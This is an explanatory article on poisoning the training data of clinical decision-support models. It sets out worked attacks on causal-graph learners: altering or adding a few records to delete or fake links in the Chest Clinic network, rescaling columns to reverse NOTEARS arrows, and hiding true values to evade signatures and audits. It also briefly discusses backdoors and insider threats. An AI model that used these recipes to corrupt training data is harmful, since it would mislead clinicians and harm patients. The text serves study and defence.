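# Data poisoning of models used for expert and clinical decisions, and why it can go unnoticed

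## What does it mean to poison a decision-support model?

Data poisoning is the deliberate adding, altering or withholding of training data to change what a model learns. A decision-support model produces a diagnosis, a risk score, an estimate of how well a treatment works, or some other output that an expert consults before making a decision. Poisoning such a model may also change the expert's decision, even though nobody has lied to the expert directly.

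Suppose a chest clinic records whether each patient smokes, their X-ray result and their eventual diagnosis. A program uses these records to draw a diagram of which things depend on which. Lung cancer is ten times as common among the smokers as among the non-smokers, so the diagram has an arrow from smoking to lung cancer, and the model gives smokers a higher risk. Then someone with access to the records edits some of them, until lung cancer is about equally common in both groups, and the program runs again. Its code has no fault and nobody has broken into the computer, but the new diagram lacks the arrow, and a reader who trusts it will conclude that smoking has no bearing on lung cancer among this clinic's patients. Researchers have carried out this attack using simulated patients.

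### How records become decisions

Training means fitting a model to examples. An algorithm adjusts the model until it agrees as closely as possible with records whose outcomes the clinic already knows, so no programmer writes down a rule such as "smokers run a higher risk". Whatever regularities the records contain, including planted ones, end up in the model. In deployment, the model then makes predictions for new patients.

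Models are often trained more than once. Patients and equipment change, so a model fitted to old records gradually stops matching current patients, and its owners refit it on newer data. This gives attackers a chance to poison the new data. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an industrial example. Plant operators use models to detect cyberattacks, and they often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift. During that period, an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor so that the retrained detector later misses the real attack. A clinic that refits its model every year on its own incoming records is vulnerable in the same way.

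The model usually gives the doctor a number or a short recommendation. The doctor weighs it against the examination and the patient's history when deciding whether to order a biopsy, but does not see the records used to train the model.

Some models inform a policy for many patients instead of a decision about one. The average treatment effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating nobody, where $Y(1)$ is a patient's outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, so an analyst has to estimate the difference from records of each patient's condition beforehand, treatment and outcome.

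### Kinds of attack

Poisoning happens before or during training, whereas tampering with the inputs to a finished model is what security researchers call evasion. Someone who alters an X-ray image before it reaches the model can change that patient's result, but the model still works properly for the next patient. A poisoned model can give wrong answers even when nobody has tampered with its inputs, so inspecting the patient's file will not reveal the cause.

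A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a scan. The attacker adds examples containing the trigger to the training data and later puts the trigger into the input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. A backdoored model can behave normally on inputs without the trigger.

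Attacks also differ in what the adversary wants. An indiscriminate attack degrades the whole model, ideally until it is unusable. An early example, designed in 2008 against spam filters, fed the filter spam full of words from legitimate mail so that it would start discarding legitimate mail. A targeted attack aims for one chosen change, such as a different prediction for a few patients or the loss of a single arrow in a diagram. NIST also describes attacks on a subpopulation with shared features, which in medicine could be patients of one age group or ethnicity. Targeted attacks are the greater worry for decision support because a model with one altered conclusion can stay in service, whereas a clinic will probably notice if a model's measured accuracy collapses and stop using it.

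NIST's definition of poisoning covers both inserting and modifying records. An adversary might insert forged patients, or real ones chosen for their effect. They might also modify existing records, for example by changing a smoker into a non-smoker or changing the diagnosis itself. The adversary often can't change the diagnosis, because a pathologist assigns it separately, so researchers also study "clean-label" attacks, in which the adversary controls everything in a record except the outcome attached to it. Poisoning can also involve withholding data. *Deception by Omission* (2023) describes adversarial missingness, in which the adversary hides selected true values without falsifying any.

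The poisoning budget is the number or share of records that an adversary can control. Kim (2026) points out in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* that a budget has no stable meaning until the analyst also states which records would pass as plausible, how many each source may contribute, and exactly how the analysis treats them. Ten extra patients from one small hospital might stand out, while ten spread across a national registry would not. The adversary's knowledge also matters. Much research assumes that the adversary knows the data and the model fully. This assumption favors the attacker, and researchers usually make it to find out how bad the worst case could be.

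### Who could do it, and why

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) treats insiders with routine access as the main threat. It lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document care in electronic records, data analysts and research coordinators. They can poison a model without touching its code or the machines it runs on, because entering and correcting data is already their job. Possible motives include harming a particular group of patients, sabotaging the institution and personal gain. In one scenario, an insider feeds false feedback to a system that schedules operating rooms, and the schedule comes to favour certain providers. In another, someone at an organ-allocation network manipulates historical data so that a matching model favours certain transplant centres.

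Data suppliers are further from the patient and can reach more models. Studies of treatment effects often pool records from hospitals, registries, contractors, vendors and brokers. Kim notes that quality controls vary among these sources, so some may be able to add strategically chosen records that pass routine validation. A supplier with a stake in a drug would gain if the drug's estimated effect crossed the threshold at which a regulator or guideline committee acts. Suppliers of finished models pose a related risk. Many hospitals adapt a general medical model bought from outside, and Abtahi imagines a state-backed group, a competitor or an employee poisoning such a model at its source, which could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once.

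When hospitals train a model together, the attacker could be one of them. Hospitals sometimes do this through federated learning, in which each site trains the shared model on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the other hospitals from inspecting the data behind a suspicious contribution. Abtahi assumes one compromised hospital among many honest ones. That hospital can alter its own data or the changes it sends, but it cannot see other hospitals' patient data. Altering the changes directly is, strictly speaking, model poisoning rather than data poisoning. The hospital might want to weaken a rival's diagnostic service, or an intruder might have broken into its systems.

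People with no connection to a hospital could also poison a language model, because developers train these models largely on text collected from the internet. Anyone who publishes a web page may be contributing training data. NIST warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. Someone selling a doubtful remedy, for example, would have an obvious reason to try.

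Adversaries could also pose as patients. Abtahi describes a group that books visits and recites scripted medical histories, which an AI note-taker writes into the hospital's records. The histories then enter the training data of every model trained on those records. The estimated cost is between $50,000 and $200,000. Abtahi gives the scenario a low confidence rating and knows of no precedent. All eight of the paper's scenarios are projections rather than reports of actual incidents. They are good evidence of who has the access to poison a model, but provide very little evidence of how often anyone has used it.

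### The Chest Clinic network

The diagram in the smoking example is a Bayesian network, a directed graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. The graph has no cycles, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Experts may draw such a graph by hand, or an algorithm may infer the arrows from data, in which case it is called a learned graph.

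The standard small example, known as Asia or Chest Clinic, comes from Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (1988). MultiBUGS's *Asia* summarises it: a patient arrives at a fictitious clinic short of breath after a trip to Asia, and the task is to find the cause, which may be tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, several of these, or none. A recent visit to Asia raises the chance of tuberculosis, smoking raises the chance of both lung cancer and bronchitis, and a single chest X-ray cannot distinguish tuberculosis from lung cancer. The percentages here come from *Conditional probability tables for the chest clinic example*, a page of software documentation.

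| Variable | Arrows from | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia (A) | none | 1% |
| Smoking (S) | none | 50% |
| Tuberculosis (T) | A | 5% after a visit, otherwise 1% |
| Lung cancer (L) | S | 10% in smokers, 1% in non-smokers |
| Bronchitis (B) | S | 60% in smokers, 30% in non-smokers |
| Tuberculosis or lung cancer (E) | T and L | certain with either disease, otherwise impossible |
| Abnormal X-ray (X) | E | 98% if E, otherwise 5% |
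| Shortness of breath (D) | B and E | 90% with both, 80% with B only, 70% with E only, 10% with neither |

The probability of any complete patient is the product of one entry per row:

$$P(A,S,T,L,B,E,X,D) = P(A)\,P(S)\,P(T|A)\,P(L|S)\,P(B|S)\,P(E|T,L)\,P(X|E)\,P(D|B,E)$$

Eight yes-or-no variables allow 256 different combinations of values for a patient, so a full list of probabilities would need 255 separate numbers. With its eight arrows, the network needs only 18, according to bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a public collection of such networks. It needs fewer because each missing arrow stands for a conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a set of other variables if, once the values in that set are known, learning the value of one does not change the probability of the other.

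Two arrows can meet at a variable in three ways, and the way they meet determines which independences hold. In a serial connection, one arrow enters the variable and the other leaves it, as in the path from the visit to Asia through tuberculosis to E. A doctor can learn something about E from the travel history, but only if they don't already know whether the patient has tuberculosis.

In a diverging connection, both arrows point away from the middle variable, as they do from smoking to lung cancer and bronchitis. The two diseases are therefore correlated in the clinic's records. According to the table, 7% of patients with bronchitis have lung cancer, compared with 4.3% of those without it. Among smokers, the rate is 10% with or without bronchitis.

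In a converging connection, knowing the middle variable makes the two outer variables dependent, whereas in the other two connections it removes their dependence. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both point into E, and they are independent across the clinic's patients as a whole. If a patient is known to have at least one of them, the chance of lung cancer is 85%. If a test then finds tuberculosis, that chance falls to 5.5%, because the tuberculosis already accounts for E. A converging connection is called a v-structure when there is no arrow between the outer variables. The Chest Clinic network contains two, one at E and one at shortness of breath, where bronchitis and E meet.

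The same arithmetic shows how much a single arrow can matter to a doctor. Given only an abnormal X-ray, the network puts the chance of lung cancer at 65% for a smoker and 14% for a non-smoker. Deleting the arrow from smoking to lung cancer, while keeping the overall rate of the disease the same, changes both figures to 49%, which wouldn't look absurd to a doctor reading it on a screen.

### Why several graphs fit the same data

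Even when nobody has tampered with the records, an algorithm that learns a causal graph from them cannot always determine which variable causes which. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) illustrates this with three variables. The graphs a → b → c, a ← b → c and a ← b ← c make different causal claims but fit any set of data equally well. This is because $P(a)P(b|a)$ and $P(b)P(a|b)$ both equal the probability of a and b together, so the probabilities for one graph can be calculated from those for another. All three graphs imply that a and c are independent given b. The v-structure a → b ← c instead implies that a and c are independent when b is ignored.

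Two graphs imply the same independences if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. All the graphs that share these features form a Markov equivalence class, and observational data alone cannot distinguish them.

For the Chest Clinic network, the class has six members. The two v-structures fix four arrows, and the arrow from E to the X-ray is also fixed because reversing it would create a new v-structure at E. Of the three remaining links, the one between the visit to Asia and tuberculosis can point either way, and the two at smoking can point in any combination except both into smoking, which would also create a new v-structure. So four of the six graphs have an arrow from lung cancer or bronchitis to smoking, which no doctor would accept, but no quantity of patient records would rule any of them out. When a clinic's learned graph shows smoking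 leading to lung cancer, the link comes from the data, but its direction comes from medical knowledge, the order of events in time, or an arbitrary choice in the software.

This distinguishes substantial changes in a learned graph from cosmetic ones. If an arrow reverses but the graph stays in the same equivalence class, it still implies the same independences. If a link appears or disappears, the class has changed, so the data must have changed in a way that affected the algorithm's tests.

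Verma and Pearl also sketch how to recover a class from data. For every pair of variables, the procedure searches for a set of other variables that makes the pair independent, and it draws a link if no such set exists. It then identifies the v-structures and adds any directions that these force. The PC algorithm, a widely used method, follows the same plan by running many tests of conditional independence on the records. Each test has a threshold, and its result determines whether a link is kept. An adversary who wants to remove a link therefore has to make two variables look independent when they are not. Such false independences can also arise by coincidence, if the probabilities in a network cancel exactly, and Verma and Pearl cite an argument that this is so rare that a learner may ignore it. That argument is reasonable for data that nobody has arranged, but an adversary can pick records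 to produce the coincidence.

*Asia (synthetic) data set by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*, a page in bnlearn's documentation, warns that standard learning algorithms cannot recover the true Chest Clinic graph because E is fully determined by its two causes, tuberculosis and lung cancer. Among patients with the same status for both diseases, E never varies, so a test within such a group finds no dependence between E and the X-ray, and the algorithm may drop an arrow that belongs in the graph. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence of tampering, because untampered records can produce one too.

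## How few records does it take to change a learned graph?

In experiments on 10,000 simulated Chest Clinic patients, researchers removed one arrow from the learned graph by altering three records, and created a false arrow by adding three records. So few records can be enough because the PC algorithm turns counts of patients into yes-or-no decisions, and some of those decisions depend on very few patients.

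### How the PC algorithm draws a graph

*PC — Peter–Clark Algorithm*, a manual page for the causal analysis software Tetrad, divides the method into a search for links and a search for their directions.

The algorithm begins by linking every variable to every other, which gives 28 links for the eight Chest Clinic variables. In the first round it tests each pair across all patients and deletes the link if the two variables look independent. In the next round it tests each remaining pair again within groups of patients who share the same value of a third variable that is still linked to either member of the pair. Later rounds hold two such variables fixed at a time, then three. Whenever the algorithm deletes a link, it stores the variables it was holding fixed, which form the pair's separating set. The links that remain after every round make up the skeleton, which is the graph without arrowheads.

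The link between bronchitis and lung cancer, for example, should remain after the first round, because smoking makes the two correlated. In the second round the algorithm holds smoking fixed and the correlation disappears, so it removes the link and records smoking as the separating set.

The algorithm then looks for v-structures by examining every path of two links whose outer variables are not linked to each other. If the middle variable is not in the outer pair's separating set, both arrows must point into it. Tuberculosis and lung cancer are independent across all patients, so their separating set is empty, and each should have an arrow into E, the variable that records whether a patient has either disease. Smoking is in the separating set of bronchitis and lung cancer, so these three variables do not form a v-structure.

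Finally, the algorithm directs any link whose opposite direction would create a new v-structure or a cycle. *Constraint-Based Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, a set of lecture notes, adds a third rule that applies to certain groups of four variables and follows from the same two prohibitions. The remaining links have no arrowhead, although some programs choose a direction for them at random.

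Everything depends on the independence tests. For yes-or-no variables the usual one is the chi-square test, which compares the number of patients in each cell of a table with the number expected if the variables were independent:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{cells}} \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

The analyst chooses a significance level, typically 5%, which is the share of independent pairs that the test will wrongly classify as dependent. At 5%, the threshold for two yes-or-no variables is 3.84. The link stays if the test statistic is above that threshold and is removed if it is below, however small the margin.

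### Three patients and one arrow

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have visited Asia, and 5 of those have tuberculosis. Of the other 9,900, 99 have it. If travel made no difference, about one visitor would have the disease. Someone then reclassifies the sick visitors as healthy, one at a time.

| Visitors recorded with tuberculosis | Chi-square | Link to tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (true records) | 15.4 | stays |
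| 4 | 8.7 | stays |
| 3 | 3.9 | stays, barely |
| 2 | 1.0 | disappears |

Changing three of the 10,000 records is enough because almost all the evidence for this arrow comes from five people, the visitors with tuberculosis. In the true records, their cell contributes 15.1 of the total 15.4.

Collecting more data makes the attack harder for an adversary who can edit only a few records, but not for one who controls a fixed share of them. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, an adversary would have to reclassify 34 visitors instead of 3, which is still about 3 records in every 10,000.

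The number of records needed also depends on the test. Statisticians usually distrust the chi-square threshold when an expected count is below five, and here it is about one. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly, gives a p-value of about 0.08 when three visitors still have tuberculosis. That is above 0.05, so with this test two altered records would remove the arrow.

The arrow can also vanish by chance. The network predicts an average of five sick visitors in a sample of 10,000, but about one sample in eight would have two or fewer, and PC would then usually leave out the arrow. Because this happens fairly often without an attack, an adversary needs to change only a few records to remove the arrow, and the removal is hard to recognise as deliberate.

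### How one test redirects other arrows

A changed test can also affect arrows between variables whose own tests have not changed. The lecture notes work through a real data set in which this effect can be traced exactly. It records the sex, IQ, family social status, parental encouragement and college plans of 10,318 American high-school seniors.

At a significance level of 0.04, PC finds sex independent of IQ and social status. It also finds sex independent of college plans among students with the same level of encouragement. The p-value for this last test, the probability of a chi-square at least this large if the variables were independent, is 0.075. These results leave sex linked only to encouragement. The v-structure step then points arrows from sex, IQ and social status into encouragement. The link between encouragement and college plans must point towards college plans, because the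 reverse would create a new v-structure with sex. The notes present the finished graph as evidence that any influence of sex on college plans passes through the parents.

A p-value of 0.075 corresponds here to a chi-square of about 5.2, and the threshold is about 6.4. If an adversary pushed the statistic past that threshold, and no later test removed the link, sex would keep a direct link to college plans. The v-structure step would then draw an arrow from sex to college plans. The link between encouragement and college plans would lose its direction, because sex would now be linked to both and reversing the arrow would no longer create a new v-structure. Changing the result of one test would therefore add a direct influence of sex on college plans and remove the graph's evidence that encouragement shapes those plans.

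According to *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024), most classical algorithms are unstable in how they direct links, and an error in one link may spread through the graph. In the original PC algorithm, listing the same columns in a different order can also change the graph, because deleting a link immediately changes which variables are available for separating sets in the next test. *A fast PC algorithm for high dimensional causal discovery with multi-core PCs* (2015) describes a variant that updates the available variables only at the end of each round. This makes the skeleton independent of column order, but a test that an adversary has pushed across its threshold still affects every later round.

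Untampered data can also reverse arrows. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012) proves that a consistent method, one that reaches the right answer in the limit of unlimited data, can reverse an inferred direction any number of times as more evidence and new variables arrive, however strong the earlier evidence looked. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, but because it can happen, a reversed arrow after a model's annual refit does not show that anyone tampered with the records.

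### The Chest Clinic experiments

A group at the University of South Carolina that included Alsuwat, Alsuwat and Valtorta published the founding study of poisoning against PC in 2018. The group generated 10,000 patients from the Chest Clinic network, ran a commercial version of PC on them at the 5% significance level, then poisoned the data and ran the algorithm again. In the 2020 journal version, Alsuwat and colleagues state the problem in general form. They start with a data set and a desired graph that differs by one missing, added or reversed link, and ask for the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that makes PC return that graph.

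The 2018 study distinguishes attacks that aim only to make the model invalid from targeted attacks. These are its counts:

| Change to the learned graph | Poisoned records |
|---|---|
| Add a link between visit to Asia and E | 3 added |
| Add a link between bronchitis and lung cancer | 13 added |
| Add a link between smoking and E | 40 added |
| Add a link between smoking and shortness of breath | 74 added |
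| Add a link between tuberculosis and lung cancer | 8 added |
| Delete the link between visit to Asia and tuberculosis | 3 altered |
| Delete the link between smoking and lung cancer | 114 altered |

The first four additions needed few records partly because each joins two variables that are already correlated through others. PC is supposed to discard such a link once it holds the right variables fixed, so the adversary only has to leave a little correlation at that stage. The fifth addition links tuberculosis and lung cancer, which breaks the v-structure at E because a v-structure requires two causes with no link between them. When the group used 17 records for that attack instead of 8, the algorithm behaved unstably. The three alterations that removed the effect of travel match the arithmetic in the worked example.

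The targeted attack combined two of these changes. The group wanted a graph in which smoking causes shortness of breath but not lung cancer. It altered 114 records to delete the link between smoking and lung cancer, then added 74 to create the link between smoking and shortness of breath. Together these amount to just under 2% of the original data set, and each step stayed within the group's 5% limit on added records.

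The figure of 114 is lower than one would expect from a simple table of smoking and lung cancer. By the network's percentages, about 500 of the 5,000 smokers and 50 of the 5,000 non-smokers have lung cancer. An adversary would have to alter more than 200 records, even when choosing them as efficiently as possible, to make the disease look about equally common in both groups, as in the opening example of the chest clinic. But PC deletes a link as soon as any one of its tests finds independence, and a test within a smaller group of patients can find it after fewer changes. Such a test probably removed the link here. If so, lung cancer would still be at least twice as common among smokers in the poisoned records, and a doctor who tabulated the two variables would see an association that is missing from the graph.

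The group draws the new link from smoking to shortness of breath when stating its aim, but from shortness of breath to smoking when reporting the result. The version of PC in these experiments chooses the last undecided directions at random. Because breathlessness is not a plausible cause of smoking, a reader would probably reverse the arrow without much thought and conclude, as the adversary intended, that smoking causes shortness of breath.

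### Which links are easiest to attack

To choose its targets, the group devised a measure of link strength. For each combination of values of the two variables, it estimates a probability, such as the chance of tuberculosis among people who visited Asia. It expresses the uncertainty in that estimate as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values between 0 and 1. With many patients the curve is tall and narrow, and with few it is low and wide. The link strength is the height of the lowest curve, measured at its mean:

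$$L_S(X \to Y) = \min_{x,\,y} \; f_{xy}(m_{xy})$$

where $f_{xy}$ is the curve for the combination $x, y$ and $m_{xy}$ is its mean. In the worked example, if the analyst starts with no preference for any value, the curve for the 5 sick visitors out of 100 has a height of about 17. The curve for the 99 sick patients out of the 9,900 others has a height of about 400. The lower figure sets the strength, so the link is weak.

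A link is "weak" in this sense when few patients support some part of it, which has little to do with the size of the medical effect. The link between visiting Asia and tuberculosis is weak even though a visit multiplies the risk by five. This is a concern in medicine, where rare exposures and rare diseases can matter a great deal. A link between an uncommon drug and a severe side effect would tend to be weak in the same way.

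The group also uses the measure to rank false links by how believable they would be, with the highest score counting as the most believable. The measure identified the easiest link to delete, but its value for choosing additions is less clear. Among five candidates, the link between bronchitis and lung cancer ranked first, but adding it took 13 records. Adding another candidate, the link between tuberculosis and lung cancer, took only 8.

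The number of records needed also depends on which patients the adversary invents. To add the link between smoking and shortness of breath, the group needed 74 breathless smokers, 272 breathless non-smokers, 1,120 smokers who breathed normally, or 1,701 non-smokers who breathed normally. The last two figures are far above 500, which is 5% of the data set. The group attributes this to a record having more effect in a cell that already contributes more to the chi-square statistic. In a two-by-two table, the gap between observed and expected counts is the same size in all four cells, so the cells with the smallest expected counts contribute most. Only about 44% of these patients should be short of breath, which is why the breathless cells needed fewer added records.

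This does not explain why breathless smokers required so many fewer records than breathless non-smokers, since the two cells contribute about equally according to the network's percentages. Perhaps the first group reinforces an association already in the data, whereas the second has to cancel it before creating the opposite one. But by the same reasoning, non-smokers who breathe normally should require fewer records than smokers who do, and they required more. The rule is a useful guide for these data, but it does not give the exact number of poisoned records needed.

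Conversely, the group found that the fastest way to delete a link is to move records out of the cell that contributes most and into the one that contributes least.

### What the counts depend on

These numbers come from a single simulated data set. Another sample from the same network could contain three sick visitors or eight, which would change the number of records needed to remove the travel arrow. The numbers are examples of what can happen, and one sample is not enough to estimate how many records an attack needs on average or how much that varies.

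The adversary in the experiments also used the table of counts to choose the best cell and reran PC on the poisoned data to find the smallest number of records that would change the graph. An analyst inside the hospital might be able to do both. A technician who can edit records but cannot see the whole data set would have to guess, and would probably use more records than necessary or too few to change the graph. The experiments also do not show whether a data manager would notice 74 new patients who all smoke and are short of breath.

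Even before the attack, PC learned a graph in a different Markov equivalence class from the true Chest Clinic network. The group used this faulty graph as its baseline, so each count is the number of records needed to change the graph PC happened to learn. Some of the counts might have been higher or lower if PC had recovered the true graph.

In larger networks, the number of records an adversary must change may rise or fall, depending on the goal. More variables mean more tests, so at least one result is more likely to lie within a few records of its threshold, which helps an adversary who would be satisfied with any damage. Deleting a chosen link may also become easier, because PC removes a link after a single finding of independence and has more separating sets to try. Adding a chosen link may become harder, because the pair has to look dependent in every one of those tests.

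Later work by members of the group stayed close to the original example. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* extends the attack to poisoned records that arrive over several batches, again for a small network. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Latent Variables in Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alzahrani, Alsuwat and Alsuwat, 2024) tests a detection method on the same eight variables.

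### Real data and other algorithms

Most evidence from real data comes from studies without an adversary. In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) applied PC and three other algorithms to 23 data sets about software projects. They compared graphs learned from successive versions of a program, from different projects doing the same task, from random samples containing 90% of the same records, and with small changes to the algorithm's settings. More than half of the links changed across these comparisons. In the graph for one version of a program called Ant, the number of lines of code influences the number of bugs, but in the graph for another version the direction is reversed.

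Hulse and colleagues compare two graphs by dividing the number of arrows the graphs share by the number that appear in either. When two different algorithms analysed the same data, the median was 0.25. They warn that this comparison may overstate the instability, and successive releases of one program gave much more stable results. Their data are about software, so the percentages don't carry over to hospitals. Still, if randomly omitting a tenth of the records can rearrange a graph, an adversary who chooses the records should be able to do so with far fewer. Changing one chosen arrow without affecting the others may be harder in such an unstable graph, but an analyst used to seeing arrows appear and disappear is also less likely to investigate when one does.

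Instead of using thresholds as PC does, score-based methods such as GES score every candidate graph on how well it fits the data, subtract a penalty for complexity and search for the best total. But a link still has to improve the fit by more than its penalty to be included. Under a common score, the Bayesian information criterion, the link between travel and tuberculosis in the worked example improves the fit by 8.1 and has a penalty of 9.2, so the method leaves it out even when the data are unaltered. Reclassifying one healthy visitor as having tuberculosis raises the improvement to 11.5, and the method adds the link. In this example the score-based method is more fragile than PC, although the change adds a link instead of removing one.

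*Causal-Copilot* (2025) reports that two score-based methods, XGES and GRaSP, stay accurate under considerable random measurement error when the relationships between variables are linear. But random errors are spread across all the records and partly cancel out, whereas an adversary would put every error where it most changes the learned graph.

Other recent methods replace the search over separate graphs with continuous optimisation. They treat the strength of every possible arrow as an adjustable number and use a mathematical constraint to rule out cycles. NOTEARS is the best-known example, and DAGMA is a later one. Researchers often compare such methods by structural Hamming distance, which *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) defines as the number of arrows that must be added, deleted or reversed to turn the learned graph into the true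 one. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) measured this distance on simulated brain images. In one test it was one for NOTEARS, two for DAGMA, and nine each for PC and GES. About 82% of the links that PC and GES drew were false.

In another test, two variables both affected one brain region. PC and GES found both links. The continuous methods, NOTEARS and DAGMA, drew cleaner graphs but found only one. This experiment had no adversary either, so it shows how much each method gets wrong by itself, but not what it would take to change a graph deliberately.

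*Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (Seng, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) turns a weakness of NOTEARS into a targeted attack. The standard version minimises squared error, so it tends to draw arrows from variables with low variance to variables with higher variance. Variance depends on the units, so a length in centimetres has 10,000 times the variance of the same length in metres. An adversary can therefore choose a graph and multiply whole columns by constants until every variable has a higher variance than its causes in that graph.

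Seng and colleagues tested rescaling attacks on samples of 10,000 from graphs with three variables. When they could rescale all the columns, every attack they attempted succeeded, including reversing an entire chain of causes. When they could rescale only some columns, success depended on the strength of the relationships and on the algorithm's settings. Rescaling cannot create or remove a dependence in the data, so it mainly reverses existing arrows, although it sometimes adds extra links as a side effect.

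Counting poisoned records makes little sense for this attack, because it changes every value in a column. If the column's label is updated too, none of the values is false, and in a hospital the change could look like a routine conversion of laboratory results to different units. Putting all variables on a common scale before training would stop an adversary from using scale to change the graph. However, earlier work that Seng and colleagues build on found that NOTEARS also performs worse on such data, because differences in spread had partly helped it find the right graph. In a later paper, *Learning Large DAGs is Harder than you Think*, Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2024) argue that many of the error measures used for learning graphs can be lowest for the wrong graph.

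Researchers have also designed learners for corrupted data. In *Distributionally Robust Skeleton Learning of Discrete Bayesian Networks*, Li and Ziebart (2023) predict each variable from all the others, instead of using independence tests, and keep a link where the prediction depends on it. They choose the prediction rule that does best in the worst case over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method recovers the exact skeleton, which shows which variables are linked but not the directions of the links. The number of records it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, provided no variable has too many links.

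An earlier paper, *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2016), gives an algorithm for learning a network's probabilities when an adversary has arbitrarily corrupted a fixed share of the records. The error in the learned distribution is guaranteed to stay nearly proportional to that share, however many variables there are. The algorithm takes the graph as given, so it would protect the probabilities in a network drawn by experts, but not arrows learned from the same records.

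## Can an adversary mislead a model using only true data?

Suppose a clinic has records of 100 smokers, 30 of whom have a certain illness, and 100 non-smokers, 10 of whom have it. Someone withholds the records of 22 ill smokers before the data reaches an analyst. The analyst sees 8 ill patients among 78 smokers (10.3%) and 10 among 100 non-smokers (10%). Smoking now seems unrelated to the illness, although every record the analyst has is true.

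The chi-square statistic for the two variables falls from 12.5 to nearly zero. Withholding just 13 ill smokers would bring it below the threshold of 3.84, and the PC algorithm would delete the link. The adversary could instead keep all 200 patients in the data and blank out 22 diagnoses, which has the same effect if the analyst discards patients without a diagnosis.

### Why signatures and record checks miss omissions

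A digital signature is a code that a laboratory instrument or hospital system computes from a record using a secret key. Anyone can check the code against the record, and the check fails if even one digit has changed, so an adversary without the key can't alter or invent a record without being detected. But a valid signature proves only that its record is genuine. It doesn't show whether other records are missing. Even if the instrument signs each value separately, an adversary can delete some values, leaving blank fields with no signatures to check, and the signatures on the rest will still be valid.

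An auditor who checks a sample of the recorded diagnoses against patients' charts will find that they all match. Software that searches for outliers will find no strange values either, and hiding a value cannot create an impossible combination in a record, as careless falsification might. An independent count of patients would reveal that whole records are missing, but blank fields are normal in medical data because patients miss appointments and doctors skip tests they consider unnecessary.

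### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what caused it to be missing. Values are missing completely at random if the cause has nothing to do with the data, as when a laboratory drops some blood samples. They are missing at random if the cause depends only on values the analyst can see. For example, a clinic might test older patients less often but record everyone's age, and the analyst can then correct for this by comparing patients of the same age. Values are missing not at random if the cause also depends on values the analyst cannot see. This can happen without an adversary, as when the sickest patients are too ill to come in for a test, but an adversary can also cause it deliberately by hiding diagnoses because they are positive.

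An analyst generally cannot tell from the data alone which kind of missingness is present. In the clinic example, the analyst sees 8 ill smokers, 70 healthy smokers and 22 smokers whose diagnoses are blank. If the diagnoses are missing at random, about 10% of smokers are ill. If all 22 are healthy, the rate is 8%, and if all 22 are ill, it is 30%. The analyst's file is identical in every case. A file ten times as large with the same proportions would leave the same range, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

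Analysts usually assume that data are missing at random. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) cites a handbook's claim that 99% of them do so, directly or indirectly. An adversary can exploit this assumption. Theoretical work on how much damage is possible is still at an early stage. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who inspects the data and then deletes a limited share of each column, and describes regression under these conditions as poorly understood.

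### Making the remaining records tell a different story

*Deception by Omission*, an earlier paper by Koyuncu's group, describes adversarial missingness as a problem with three parties. The adversary is a data provider who has complete, true records and hides some values before passing them on. A modeller learns a causal graph from this partial data. An optional auditor, who has some independent data, checks whether the graph is plausible.

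The adversary starts with a target graph, usually the true graph with one arrow removed. It wants the modeller to learn that graph, while hiding few enough values that the modeller doesn't reject the data as too incomplete. To get past the auditor, the target must also imply a distribution of patients close to the true one. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

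where $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ the target. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. These aims conflict, so the group splits the problem in two. The adversary first finds the distribution closest to the truth that lacks the unwanted arrow, and then works out which values to hide so that the modeller arrives at it.

The adversary can do the second step with rejection sampling, a standard method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. In the clinic example, the closest distribution with no link between smoking and illness still has half the patients as smokers, but 20% of each group is ill, which keeps the overall illness rate at 20%. For each category, the adversary divides the number of patients wanted by the number who exist. The largest ratio is 2, for ill non-smokers, so the adversary divides every ratio by 2 to get the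 chance that a record in that category stays visible.

| Category | Actual patients | Wanted, out of 200 | Ratio | Chance of staying visible | Expected visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, ill | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 33% | 10 |
| Smoker, healthy | 70 | 80 | 1.14 | 57% | 40 |
| Non-smoker, ill | 10 | 20 | 2.00 | 100% | 10 |
| Non-smoker, healthy | 90 | 80 | 0.89 | 44% | 40 |

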